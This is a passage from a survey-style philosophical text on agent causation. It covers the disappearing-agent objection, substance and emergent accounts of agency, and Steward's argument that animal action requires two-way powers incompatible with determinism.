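Velleman attacks it by naming a mental state that plays the agent's part: the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he describes in passages that Runyan quotes in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*. When we say that the thief turns his mind to his motives, this desire is turning it. The desire drives his weighing of the motives, and when one of them seems to give him the strongest reason, it adds its own force to that motive. The thief can disown his greed and his wish to keep his promise, but he cannot easily stand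 back from the desire to act for reasons, because to stand back and judge is to be moved by it. Velleman calls the desire "functionally identical" to the agent, meaning that it does what we say the agent does, not that the thief is a desire.

Derk Pereboom objects that this desire to do what one has most reason to do cannot settle a decision when the reasons are equal. Runyan describes Pereboom's example, which comes from the philosopher Mark Balaguer. Ralph could move to New York, where he hopes to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, or stay in Mayberry, where he hopes to marry Robbi Anna and manage a restaurant. The two options attract him equally, and he just decides to go. The desire favours neither option, so on Velleman's account nothing about Ralph can settle which one he chooses.

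This is a problem mainly for libertarians who accept Velleman's account. A determinist can say that some small fact about Ralph's state of mind determined his choice, even if Ralph didn't notice it. Nor is it clear that agent causation does better. If we say that Ralph himself settled the matter, we still haven't explained why he chose New York. Leibniz raised much the same difficulty for Samuel Clarke.

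Michael Bratman, another reductionist, proposes that a person governs her own action when it comes from a policy about which of her desires to treat as reasons. Hornsby doubts that ordinary people have such policies. A considerate man doesn't seem to have a policy about his own deliberation, and self-government is not limited to the few times a day when a special state takes effect. Her criticism applies less clearly to Velleman's desire, which most adults probably do have. But in *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby rejects his whole project of looking for an agent among the workings of the mind. She thinks we should look instead at the person's place in the world.

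### Two causes of one result

If a person's mental states cause her arm to rise, it can seem that she has nothing left to do. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, traces this worry to an assumption that she and her mental states cannot both be causes. Philosophers of mind have long discussed a similar assumption in what they call the exclusion problem. If the firing of neurons causes your hand to close round a cup, it can seem that your wanting the cup does not cause this.

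Himmelreich sets out the case of the agent as four claims that cannot all be true: your mental states cause the cup to be in your hand; you cause it to be there; you are distinct from your mental states and belong to a different level of description; and distinct things at different levels never both cause the same result. Chisholm would reject the claim about mental states, at least for free actions, and some reductionists reject the claim that you are a cause. Himmelreich notes that few writers on agency have considered rejecting the last claim, the exclusion principle, although Alvin Goldman did so in 1970.

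There are good reasons to give up the principle. It is plausible when causes are independent. If two marksmen hit a target at the same moment and either bullet would have knocked it over, there is one more cause than needed, and it would be surprising if this happened every time. But Karen Bennett has argued that causes at different levels are not like this. If your wanting the cup depends on what your neurons are doing, the two are not independent causes. The principle is also risky for believers in agent causation to use. If an agent's causing the result means that her desires do not, someone can use the same principle to argue that her neurons cause it and she does not.

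Dropping the principle removes the most obvious reason for Franklin's second premise, but it doesn't show that a person's causing something consists in events. Himmelreich sets that question aside, so a defender of irreducible agents could also drop the principle and say that an agent and her mental states are both basic causes.

Himmelreich also sketches a way to keep the principle and make the agent the cause. It uses Christian List and Peter Menzies's theory that a cause must make a difference to its effect. In similar situations, the effect must occur when the cause is present and not occur when it is absent. Suppose that Jane wants a cup, and that a slightly different pattern of neural firing would have given her the same desire and the same movement. Then the desire makes the difference, rather than the particular pattern. Perhaps the agent likewise makes the difference, rather than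 the particular desire. This last step looks doubtful, because if Jane had not wanted the cup, she would still have been present but the cup would have stayed on the table. Himmelreich tries to avoid this problem by referring to the agent at the time of her acting, but that presupposes the acting we wanted to explain.

### An agent made up of her mental life

Wallace agrees with the critics that common sense is right and people really do cause things. He thinks Velleman and others leave this unclear. If a desire stands in for the agent, we might conclude either that the agent is a cause because the desire is, or that there is only the desire and talk of an agent is a convenient shorthand.

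Wallace says that mental processes ground the agent. A ballet is not identical to its dancers' movements, but it is not separate from them either, because the dancers create it by dancing. Similarly, a lump of clay makes up a statue, although squashing it would destroy the statue and not the clay. Wallace thinks that an agent is related in this way to the processes behind her actions. He accepts Franklin's third premise, because she is not identical to those processes. But he rejects the second premise, because she has her causal powers in virtue of theirs and so does not need to be identical to them to be a cause.

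He does not think that a person is nothing but mental events. A person is an agent in a particular case when the processes that produce her behaviour fit together with the rest of her mind. This is also meant to deal with the nervous climber, whose fear loosens his grip regardless of most of what he believes and cares about. The climber drops the rope but is not an agent who drops it intentionally. Wallace says the same of someone whose compulsion makes him check the gas stove whether or not he approves of checking.

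The account explains how a person can remain a cause without being an extra item alongside her mental life, but it explains deviance less well. Someone who leaps out of the way of a car in fright may also be moved by a fear unaffected by nearly everything else she cares about, yet jumping seems to be something she did. Wallace offers only a sketch here, and would need to say how much of the mind has to be involved.

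One may also ask whether Wallace's view is reductive, since he denies that agents are identical to mental processes. He replies that reducing something means explaining it by what is more fundamental, which does not require identity. He adds that those who think agents have emergent powers must say how their view differs from his. They could answer that an emergent power does something that the parts do not, which Wallace denies. The disagreement is then about whether there is any such power, and the intuition that I raise my arm fits either answer.

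### Which beings the argument covers

If one of these replies works, the disappearing agent objection fails to show that agency is basic. If they all fail, and people do determine their own decisions, then some agents, those who weigh their motives and decide, cause things in a way that does not consist in events. This would not show that they are the only agents. A spider that weighs no motives might still have an irreducible power to move its legs, or it might act in a way that does reduce to events. Hornsby notes that Thomas Nagel, who thought that agency seems to vanish when we view the world from outside, held that one version of this puzzle arises even for spiders.

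Chisholm contrasts people with inanimate things, whose causation he takes to be a relation between events. He gives no argument for this view of inanimate causation, and he does not need one, because his conclusion is about people who are responsible for what they do. Reid, by contrast, tried to show that lifeless things have no power.

The argument may apply too widely to support a restriction on agency. A wrecking ball is not identical to its swing, or to any other event. If a thing can be a cause only by being identical to the events that do the causing, then either the ball does not knock down the wall or it does so in a way that is irreducible to events. Franklin could reply that self-determination requires the agent itself to do the causing, and that demolition does not require this of a ball. But then the requirement comes from what it is to determine one's own decision, and Franklin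 would still have to show that it holds for acting in general.

Some philosophers willingly extend the conclusion to inanimate objects. Franklin mentions a view on which all causation is the exercise of powers, so the causes are the things that have the powers, whether people or windows. Wallace says the criticism that agent causation makes human beings exceptional is unfair, because agent causation fits best with a wider view on which everyday objects are among the fundamental things. On such a view, being an irreducible cause does not distinguish a person from a wrecking ball, so anyone who thinks that only the person acts must find the difference elsewhere.

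## Why only some things would have the power to act

Suppose that a person is a basic cause, so that her raising her arm does not consist in events in her brain. Acid dissolves zinc, and a thermostat turns on the heating. Why shouldn't the acid and the thermostat be basic causes as well?

For a long time, most believers in agent causation held that agents are causes in purposive or free action, but that events do all the causing elsewhere. Randolph Clarke recalls that critics saw this exception for agents as a prime example of what P. F. Strawson called "the obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism". In the last few decades, a growing number of philosophers have stopped treating agents as an exception and hold that all sorts of things are basic causes. Others keep the exception and look for something about agents that would justify it.

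### Every substance as a cause

Lowe proposes that substances do all the causing, so agents are not exceptional in causing things as substances. Lowe (2001), in *Event causation and agent causation*, does not limit agents to rational beings. Gasser, in *Agent-causation and Its Place in Nature*, applies the idea that substances are causes to a bomb that destroys a bridge. The bomb has the power to explode, and the bridge is liable to collapse under a strong enough force. The explosion is the bomb's exercise of its power, so it is not an additional cause. Swinburne (2012), in *Agent Causation*, holds that people exercise causal power intentionally and that physical substances exercise the same kind of power without intention.

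Since a bomb is then as basic a cause as a person, the difference between them must lie in how they cause things. Lowe thought intentional causation was a distinct kind of causation with special features. In *Personal Agency* (2008), he compared the will to a radium atom's power to decay. Neither needs anything to set it off, but a person uses her will in the light of reasons.

In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) draw the opposite conclusion and count anything that makes things happen as an agent, including oxygen when it rusts iron. They do not claim that causation by agents is more fundamental than causation by events, a claim they consider too vague to assess.

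Richard Taylor argued that inanimate things are passive, whereas animals, people and God move themselves. Alvarez and Hyman answer that things are active or passive only in relation to a particular action. A boxer is active when he lands a punch and passive when he takes one. Acid, radium and volcanoes do not look passive, though sticks and stones may. Taylor also argued, much as Reid did, that it is not up to the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that the man who drops the zinc into the acid can choose whether to use his power, and can do so for a reason, but this only makes him a different kind of agent from the acid.

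These replies work against anyone who denies that inanimate things have powers. But someone who restricts agency can concede that inanimate things have powers and reserve the word "agency" for choosing for reasons. This leaves open why some things can choose and others can't, and the claim that all substances are causes does not help explain that.

Extending basic causation to everything also creates a problem for libertarians, who wanted agent causation to explain how a person herself settles what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if every substance is a basic cause, an electron may also determine what it does without anything determining it to do so. Being an undetermined basic cause would then not be enough for the control libertarians wanted.

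Gasser looks for the difference in spontaneous, goal-directed movement, which he thinks we share with other animals. He cites experiments in which seven-month-old infants watched an object move behind a screen and a second object emerge. The infants looked longer if the second object had started moving before the first touched it. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise. When people replaced the objects, the infants looked longer only if the two people touched before the second one moved. So human beings seem to distinguish very early between things that need a push to move and things that don't.

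This is evidence about how infants sort what they see, not about what gives a thing the power to act. Spontaneous change is also not unique to animals. Gasser himself says that a decaying radium atom, a neighbour's cat and a philosopher forming an intention share a basic causal structure, although he stresses that they differ in other ways.

### One relation for agents and events

Randolph Clarke tried to allow for agents as causes without introducing a special kind of causation. In 2003 he proposed that there is only one causal relation and that both agents and events can stand in it to their effects, much as a person and a company can both own a house in the same sense of "own".

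This removes one source of mystery, but it doesn't explain why acid can't stand in the relation. Something has to determine which substances can be causes, just as the law determines who can own a house. The obvious candidate is a power that agents have and acid lacks.

Clarke's own theory, set out in *An Integrated Agent‐Causal Account* (2003), partly answers the question. It holds that a free action has two causes, the agent and her having certain reasons, and that neither is enough without the other. Suppose Leo decides to tell the truth rather than lie. Both he and his recognition of the reasons for honesty cause that decision. Acid recognises no reasons, so it could never cause anything in this way.

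Clarke proposes a law of nature for beings with the agent-causal capacity: the agent causes an action only if a reason also causes it, and a reason causes an action only if the agent also does. In *Agent Causation in a Neo-Aristotelian Metaphysics*, Jacobs and O'Connor (2012) find this pairing mysterious and ask why the two causes always occur together. They also think that an agent's reasons should explain why the agent caused a decision, and not the other way round. Even if the law holds, it applies only to beings that already have the capacity, so it doesn't explain why they have it.

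Clarke himself came to doubt that substances can be causes at all. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, a review of his 2003 book, describes two of his doubts. First, causes usually change the chance of their effects before they occur, as a drought makes a fire more likely, but a person who has been there all along doesn't seem to be the sort of thing that could do this. Second, if a magnet's having a certain property attracts iron, but a person herself, and not her having any property, causes her decision, then causation works in two quite different ways.

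According to Franklin, Clarke tentatively concluded that agent causation is probably impossible. One reply to the doubt about uniformity is that substances do all the causing. Another, which Hyman suggests, is that events and substances always depend on each other to cause anything. But both replies apply to the magnet as much as to the person, so the doubt is most serious for someone who holds that agents, and only agents, are basic causes.

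### A power that comes with organisation

Timothy O'Connor thinks that a person gains a new power, to form intentions in pursuit of her aims, when her brain reaches the right kind of organisation. Simpler things lack this power because their parts are not suitably arranged. *Agent causation* (O'Connor, 1995) describes people as "not wholly moved movers", which leaves room for other causes to influence them. On his view, a person's motives make some choices more likely than others, but she produces the choice.

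This explains why acid and thermostats don't act, and it fits the fact that anaesthetics and brain injuries can take the power away. However, O'Connor needs a strong kind of emergence. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with everything being physical, from strong emergence, which is not. A traffic jam can move backwards while every car in it moves forwards, but the movements of the cars determine what the jam does. If a person were related to her neurons in that way, her power would not be basic. Wilson argues that strongly emergent free will exists, and physicists might in principle find signs of such a power.

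O'Connor's theory does not explain why this organisation produces this power, and philosophers who appeal to organisation disagree about which kind does. O'Connor has in mind beings that can consider what to do. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the simplest agents back to billions of years before such beings existed, to protocells, primitive cell-like systems that interact with their surroundings to stay alive.

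Jacobs and O'Connor defend taking the agent's power as primitive. They say this ensures that a theory allows for the power itself and not a pale substitute. That is a reason not to define the power in other terms, but it doesn't help us decide which things have it.

Another question is what has the causal power once it has emerged. Buckareff, in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, accepts that there are basic powers but argues that causation by agents is still reducible. Salt dissolves when its solubility and the water's power to dissolve it operate together. Similarly, when a person acts, her mental properties could do all the causing, even if they include new and irreducible powers. Gasser answers an objection of this kind by saying that a property is only a way that a thing is. We can distinguish a person from her properties in thought, but we cannot actually separate them and attribute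 the action to only one of them.

Gasser's reply seems reasonable, but it applies to salt as well as to people. It shows at most that things with powers are causes, so whatever sets people apart must be something special about the power that emerges.

### Souls and the bodies they go with

Some philosophers would say that acid does not act because it has no soul. Swinburne, who believes that people have immaterial souls, holds that when someone acts, she causes an event in her brain by intentionally exercising her power. Franklin points out that agent causation does not require such souls, although some critics have assumed it does.

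A soul without parts would have the advantage that its power could not be the sum of its parts' powers. But its acting might still consist in events, because its desires and intentions could cause what it does. The worry that desires leave an agent with nothing to do would arise for the soul too.

Why do souls go with human bodies and not with thermostats? Jaegwon Kim raised a related problem about what connects a soul with one body and not another. If two people fire guns at the same time and each kills someone, the paths of the bullets connect each gun with its victim. Souls that are not in space have no such paths to bodies. If we can't say what joins a soul to a human body, it's hard to say why no soul is joined to a thermostat.

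A believer can answer that God joins them. The restriction then depends on God's choice, and without knowing God's reasons we can't tell whether he gave spiders souls.

Another possibility is that a sufficiently complex brain produces a soul. In *Emergent Substances, Physical Properties, Action Explanations*, Engelhardt (2014) discusses a view of this kind, on which persons depend on their bodies but are new kinds of things with new causal powers. This would explain why thermostats have no souls, but only by appealing to organisation. Engelhardt also warns against explanations that cite a property one thing inherits from another. If I have my weight only because my body has it, we may doubt that my having it explains anything further. We may likewise doubt that a soul's tendencies explain anything further if it inherits them all from the brain.

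### A particle-for-particle copy

We can see what these explanations commit us to by asking whether an exact physical copy of a person would have the power to act. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by pure chance, turning it into a replica of him, which walks off and greets his friends.

Suppose an exact physical replica of a person could act. Then a person's physical make-up is enough for agency, at least under our laws of nature. Being born, belonging to a species with a certain ancestry, or receiving a soul by a separate act of God cannot be necessary. But the replica has the same materials as the person as well as the same organisation, so it doesn't show that organisation alone is enough. To test that, we would need to imagine a copy with the same organisation but different materials. If it could act too, anything organised that way would be an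 agent, whatever it was made of.

Even then, the power might not consist in the organisation. *Emergence in Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a traditional definition on which a property is emergent if nothing but the laws of nature ties it to its physical base. A copy of Davidson would have the power in a universe with our laws but might lack it under different laws, whereas a copy of a marble statue would have the statue's shape whatever the laws were. A defender of emergence who accepts this definition therefore has to add a law that connects the organisation with the power, and perhaps nothing explains that law.

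Jacobs and O'Connor think that laws only describe what properties are by their nature able to do. So if particles of certain kinds produce an agent when suitably arranged, particles of the same kinds would have to do so in any possible universe. This view needs no extra law, but it seems to move the unexplained fact from the law to the particles, which would have had a tendency to help produce agents long before there were any brains.

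If the replica lacks the power to act despite being physically identical to Davidson, the difference might be its history. Davidson thought that his replica would at first have no thoughts, because it had never learned what words mean through dealing with things and people. If acting requires thoughts, the replica would not be acting when it walked off.

But it is hard to see how a difference in the past alone could give one of two identical things a power to do something now. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a genuine one only in its history, so a ticket machine that accepts one will accept the other. If agency depends on history in this way, then calling something an agent partly describes where it came from, and the word does not name a basic power. Jacobs and O'Connor also hold that an agent's control depends on fairly local circumstances, not on what happened thousands of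 years ago. They use this against accounts that make causation depend on patterns across the whole universe, but it counts equally against making agency depend on remote ancestry. It does not rule out a role for more recent history.

If history isn't the difference between Davidson and his replica, perhaps the replica lacks a soul. If its body still moves as Davidson's would, then physical causes are enough to move it, and we may wonder what Davidson's soul added. If the body falls to the ground, the soul makes a physical difference that scientists might in principle detect.

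The last possibility is that Davidson and his replica differ only in that one can act and the other cannot, and nothing explains this difference. Then Davidson's friends would have no more reason to believe that he acts than that his replica does. So anyone who wants to treat agency as a brute fact should say instead that it is a brute fact that *all* beings of a certain kind can act. If the replica is of that kind, it can act too.

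### Where an explanation may stop

Every explanation stops somewhere, so appealing to a brute fact is not necessarily a mistake. The electron's charge may be a good place to stop. As far as physicists can tell, every electron has exactly the same charge, and that charge helps explain a great deal, from chemical bonds to lightning. The electron also has no known smaller parts that might explain its charge.

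It would be strange if the restriction of agency to animals were a brute fact, as fundamental as a fact about electrons. An animal has an enormous number of parts, and we already know many ways those parts affect what it can do. Animals appeared on Earth more than 13 billion years after the universe began, and evolution produced them by small steps.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar complaint in 1959 about laws connecting sensations with the brain. He could not believe that an ultimate law of nature would mention arrangements of billions of neurons. He borrowed Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for such laws, which would be unconnected to the rest of science.

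A defender of brute facts can rightly reply that nature may not be as simple as we would like, but people have given up on explanations too early before. In 1925 C. D. Broad suggested that no one could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine, however much they knew about each separately. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds. This doesn't show that agency has an explanation, but our present inability to explain it is only weak evidence that no explanation exists.

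A brute restriction would also make an apparent pattern a coincidence. The animals we are most confident can act have nervous systems that take in information and control their muscles. It would be remarkable for the two to go together if they were unrelated, and if they are related, having such a nervous system may help explain why these animals can act.

The vague border between things that can act and things that can't is a further problem for the view that the power to act is basic. An embryo a few days old cannot act, but a two-year-old child can. If a basic power is always either present or absent, it must arrive at some moment, perhaps when one more connection forms between two neurons. It would then be a brute fact that this connection made the difference rather than the one before it. We could avoid the sudden jump by agreeing with Mitchell that agency comes in degrees. But if the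 power grows as the nervous system develops, its growth is some evidence that it depends on the nervous system.

If defenders of the restriction have to stop at a brute fact, they would do better to choose a general law connecting some kind of organisation with agency than a list of the beings that act. Given the law, a biologist who discovered an unfamiliar creature could examine how it works and infer whether it is an agent, which she could not do from a list.

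### Van Inwagen on what has parts

Peter van Inwagen defended a comparable restriction in *Material Beings* (1990), although his subject was composition, not agency. He argued that several things make up a further thing only when their activity constitutes a life. On his view, particles make up cats and cabbages, but strictly speaking there are no tables, only particles arranged as we would expect a table's to be.

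It looks arbitrary that life should produce a new object when glue doesn't. Van Inwagen replied partly by criticising the alternatives. If two people shake hands and find that they cannot let go, no new object comes into existence with both of them as parts, so neither touching nor sticking together is enough. He also argued for the restriction directly. Many particles can hold up a book between them, each bearing part of the load, but he argued that they cannot share thinking in this way. Since I think, there must be one thing that does the thinking. Its particles change over the years, and they are united by taking part in my life. A cabbage doesn't think, but its particles are united in the same way, so it exists too.

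He admitted that the beginnings and edges of a life are vague, and accepted that it can be indeterminate whether some particles make up anything. Philosophers such as David Lewis considered this impossible, because they thought a thing either exists or doesn't. Someone who believes in a basic power to act faces a similar choice between a sharp border that seems arbitrary and a power whose presence can be indeterminate.

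Van Inwagen argued for his restriction rather than treating it as brute. He claimed that there is something only a single thing can do, and then asked what makes many particles into a single thing. Someone who restricts agency could similarly argue that a person's parts cannot act together in the person's place. This works only if the argument that acting is irreducible succeeds and dissolving zinc is different. The difference seems plausible, since the acid's particles can each react with a little of the metal.

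Van Inwagen's view could also help someone who thinks that all substances are basic causes. The only substances that could act would be organisms and particles. Thermostats, other machines and pools of acid would be excluded because they don't exist. Alvarez and Hyman quote Anthony Kenny's remark that it is not always easy to identify the agent in inanimate cases, and the view would explain why, since there would be no inanimate things larger than particles to identify. But bacteria, cabbages and electrons could still be agents.

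## The power to act or refrain, in rational beings and in animals

A cabbage with enough light, water and carbon dioxide photosynthesises, and it cannot do otherwise. A woman who can raise her arm can also keep it at her side. Many philosophers who restrict agency think agents differ from everything else in having two-way powers, like the woman's, rather than only one-way powers, like the cabbage's. They disagree about whether two-way powers require reason, and so about whether a spider could have one.

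### Why Aristotle and Kenny tied such powers to reason

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts heat, which can only make things hot, with the art of medicine, which can produce either health or disease. A doctor has an account of what health is. Since disease is the lack of health, she also understands disease through this account, and she can use it to cure a patient or to make him ill. Aristotle connects powers that involve such an account, which heat does not, with the rational part of the soul.

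Aristotle thinks that rational powers can't work automatically. When fire touches dry straw, the straw has to burn. If medicine worked like this, a doctor who met a suitable patient would have to cure him and make him ill at the same time. Since that is impossible, Aristotle concludes that desire or will must determine which the doctor does.

Aristotle adds that if the doctor decisively desires to cure the patient, and the circumstances are right, she must cure him. She could have refrained only if she had wanted something else, and a determinist can accept that. Most libertarians want a stronger power, which leaves both options open even when the agent's desires stay the same.

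The British philosopher Anthony Kenny revived Aristotle's distinction in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). On his account, a natural power operates whenever the conditions are right, but someone with a rational power can choose not to use it. A person who speaks Greek need not start speaking it whenever a Greek comes into the room. Kenny tied rational powers to language because he held that only beings that can give reasons can act for reasons. A dog may scratch at a door to get out, but it can't give that as its reason.

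*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) distinguishes the power to do either of two contrary things, such as healing and harming, from the power to do something or not do it. Aristotle explains a doctor's power to heal or harm by her medical knowledge, but she doesn't need that knowledge to leave a patient alone. A cat waiting outside a mousehole also seems able to hold back without having an account of anything. So even if a being needs reason to choose between healing and harming, it may not need reason to refrain.

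The same article argues that Aristotle did not believe in two-way powers. On this reading, medical knowledge only lets the doctor contemplate health and disease, and her desire moves her to act. The outcome depends on several powers working together, so no single power has two opposite results. The article also disputes Steward's claim that Aristotle described a power to act or not that other animals share. Steward relied on a translation in which "the animal" does whichever of two things it desires decisively. The Greek sentence has no word for an animal, and the surrounding sentences concern beings with rational powers. This seems right about Aristotle, but animals could have two-way powers whether or not he thought so.

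In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the lower animals have sensation "but no share in action", because actions originate in choice, and choice combines desire with reasoning about how to reach an end. He is using "action" narrowly here. He also says in the *Ethics* that children and animals do things voluntarily, though not by choice, and in the *Physics* he treats living things as causes of their own movement. So he would say that a lion chasing a deer moves itself, and would deny it only the kind of action that comes from deliberation and expresses character.

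### Davidson on belief, error and language

If Davidson is right, the lion can't perform even ordinary intentional actions. On his theory of action, a being without beliefs can't act. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that no one can have beliefs without the concept of a belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be mistaken. Suppose I think there is a coin in my pocket, and I find the pocket empty. If I am surprised, Davidson thought, I must be aware of a contrast between what I believed and how things are.

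He then argued that this contrast depends on language. Two people who talk about the same tree can find that they disagree about it, and this gives them the idea that the tree is a certain way regardless of what either of them thinks. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, summarizes the resulting position as the view that an agent must have the concepts of truth and falsity, and that thinking and acting depend on each other.

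Davidson discussed an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson saw no good way to decide whether the dog thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or to answer other such questions about a creature that can't speak. He took this as a reason to doubt that such a creature has beliefs at all.

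The difficulty may show only that our words describe a dog's beliefs imprecisely. The inference that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief also looks insufficiently supported. The dog is mistaken about where the cat is, but if it heard the cat in the maple, it would probably run there. It could correct its mistake this way without thinking about mistakes. Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show that language is the only source of the contrast between belief and truth. He said he could think of no other source, which is a weak reason to deny beliefs to almost every animal.

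### Spiders and single cells

One can also reject Davidson's starting point and say that some beings act without having beliefs. Harry Frankfurt argued for this in "The Problem of Action" (1978), where he compared a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling on strings. The legs may move in the same pattern, but only the first spider moves them. For Frankfurt, a creature acts when it guides its own movements, meaning that it can adjust them if something interferes, even if it never does. A driver who lets his car coast downhill is guiding it if he is ready to brake or steer.

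A movement can have a purpose and a cause inside the body without the person guiding it. For example, when a room gets darker, a mechanism in the eye widens a person's pupils. Frankfurt concluded that since spiders guide their movements as we do, we can't explain guidance in general using concepts that don't apply to spiders.

Frankfurt largely left open what makes the guidance the spider's own rather than the work of a mechanism inside it. This matters because a thermostat also responds to changes in temperature. Tyler Burge's "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) gives a more definite criterion, counting behaviour as primitive agency when it is coordinated, serves a function for the individual, and comes from capacities of the whole individual, not just one of its parts. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, meets this test when it swims by beating its thousands of tiny hairs, but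 its digestion doesn't, because that is the work of a subsystem. Burge does not require a paramecium to perceive or represent anything.

Burge's criterion gives a reason to exclude the thermostat, which has no interests of its own for its behaviour to serve. It also allows agency in organisms far too simple for anyone to describe as choosing. Neither Frankfurt nor Burge requires that an agent be able to refrain from acting. Even if the past and the laws of nature made their every movement inevitable, a spider could still guide its legs and a paramecium could still swim. Anyone who thinks that all agents have two-way powers, to act or to refrain, has to say what these accounts leave out.

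### Steward's argument against determinism

Helen Steward agrees with Frankfurt that spiders may be agents, but she thinks that acting takes a two-way power. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, defends a view that she also set out in her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* the same year. One can put her argument as follows:

1. To act is to settle, at the time of acting, how some part of one's body moves or changes.
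2. No one can settle what something else has already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled everything that will happen.
4. So if determinism is true, nothing acts.
5. Many animals, including human beings, act.
6. So determinism is false.

Steward holds that a person settles whether her arm goes up only if she makes one outcome happen when the other was really possible. Most incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will or moral responsibility, but Steward thinks it would rule out action itself, including an animal's action, such as a cat's walking across a room. She calls this position agency incompatibilism.

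The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Steward supports partly by appealing to weakness of will. A man can have excellent reasons to get out of bed and firmly intend to do it, yet stay there. She concludes that no combination of desires and intentions is enough to get a person moving, because the person also has to act. But the example shows only that such states sometimes fail to produce an action. When the man does get up, his intention and everything else in his brain might together have made this inevitable.

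Steward also criticises the theory that actions are movements with mental causes. People often jiggle a foot or wander around a room for no particular reason, and it seems forced to look for a belief and a desire behind each movement. Buckareff (2013), in *Helen Steward, A Metaphysics for Freedom*, replies that one intention can cover many small acts. A writer may have no separate intention to type the letter "r", but her intention to type keeps guiding her fingers. This reply works well for typing, but less well for jiggling a foot.

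Her deeper complaint is that the theory presupposes agency, which it is meant to explain. It refers to bodily movements, but we don't say that a clock or a mobile phone has a body. Steward thinks that to see something as having a body is already to see it as an agent that controls that body. If so, the theory fails as a definition of action, but each case of acting could still consist of events, as with the problem of deviant causation.

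### How much an agent must be able to avoid

Instinct looks like a problem for anyone who attributes two-way powers to animals. A bored cat that has just spotted a mouse in the grass may be unable to refrain from stalking it. Steward accepts this, but says that the cat still settles how it stalks the mouse, including its route, its speed, and where it crouches. On her view, an action must have *some* description under which the agent was able not to do it, but this need not be the description that interests us. The cat could have avoided moving its paws exactly as it did, even if it could not have avoided stalking the mouse.

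She applies the same idea to human beings. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In a version of his example that Steward takes from van Inwagen, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, a neurosurgeon who also wants Ridley shot, has put a device in Gunnar's brain that will give him an irresistible desire to shoot if he wavers. Gunnar shoots without wavering, so the device does nothing.

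Steward grants that Gunnar could not have avoided shooting Ridley. But she says that if Cosser had used the device, the shooting would not have been Gunnar's action, so Gunnar could have avoided *acting* in this way. Defenders of the causal theory would disagree, since the device would have worked by giving Gunnar a desire.

Steward admits that her reply doesn't cover every case. A mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to do anything but run in and try to rescue them, yet she surely acts. Steward again replies that the mother could have varied the details, such as which door she used or which floor she searched first.

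Such alternatives seem irrelevant to whether the mother deserves praise. Steward replies that they matter because without any alternatives there would be no agent to praise. This is not obvious. Suppose the past and the laws of nature fixed the cat's exact route, its speed and every pause. It would still watch the mouse, freeze when the mouse looked up, and place its paws carefully on dry leaves. Steward has to say that this cat would be doing nothing, while a cat whose speed was almost but not completely fixed would be stalking a mouse. Since the two cats could look and behave exactly alike, this is hard to believe unless one already accepts her first step.

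### Where the line falls

Steward thinks that agency begins at a certain level of complexity among animals, though she doesn't say exactly where. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she says that a dog can decide whether to urinate or chase a stick. A spider probably has much less freedom, but it may be able to decide where to build its web. Reid had attributed the web to mere instinct. Steward answers that instinct can give the spider its goal and still let the spider choose the means.

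Her best example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. The biologists Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one in an Australian rainforest try several ways of luring another spider out of the centre of its web. When these failed, *Portia* disappeared for about an hour. It came back on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread, swung in and ate its prey. This suggests that *Portia* can plan a route and keep to it while its prey is out of sight. The detour is weaker evidence of two-way powers, because a spider that planned its route deterministically could have made it too.

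Steward excludes plants from the class of agents because she thinks they have only one-way powers. Given sunlight and the other conditions it needs, a green plant can only photosynthesise, just as copper sulphate in water can only dissolve. She says, much as Reid would have said of acid, that inanimate things manifest their powers but do not exert them, because they cannot avoid using them.

But ruling out inevitable processes does not rule out everything Steward wants to exclude from agency. In an interview, *Free Will* (Steward and Law 2023), she lists plant growth and the motion of fluids among the processes that the laws of nature don't make predictable. If the laws leave open exactly where a root grows, a plant, too, sometimes does one thing when another was possible. Yet she doesn't think the root's direction is up to the plant.

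So the difference between animals and plants must be that an animal settles which of its possible futures comes about, not simply that it has more than one. To explain this, Steward can appeal to other features she associates with agents, such as having a point of view, wanting things and controlling a body. She also says that agency developed as animals came to have several goals that could conflict, and had to use information from their senses to decide what to do next. A thirsty animal that sees a predator at the waterhole faces such a conflict. Perhaps a plant does not, but that is an empirical claim that biologists could dispute.

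Steward says that all the agents we know of are animals, and she doubts whether we can make sense of any other kind. She thinks that when a computer opens a program, events in its parts fully explain what it does. This makes it all the more important for her to show that events in a cat's parts don't fully explain what the cat does.

### Control by the whole animal

Steward holds that two-way powers depend on how an animal is organised. Cells make up tissues, tissues organs, and organs larger systems. The animal is the system at the top and coordinates everything below it. When a cat decides to pounce, the whole cat affects its own neurons, and this influence does not consist in some parts of the cat affecting others. Philosophers call this top-down causation. Unlike Chisholm, Steward does not place the agent at the start of a chain of brain events. She identifies the cat's action with its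 causing the movements, and she thinks its control continues for as long as it acts.

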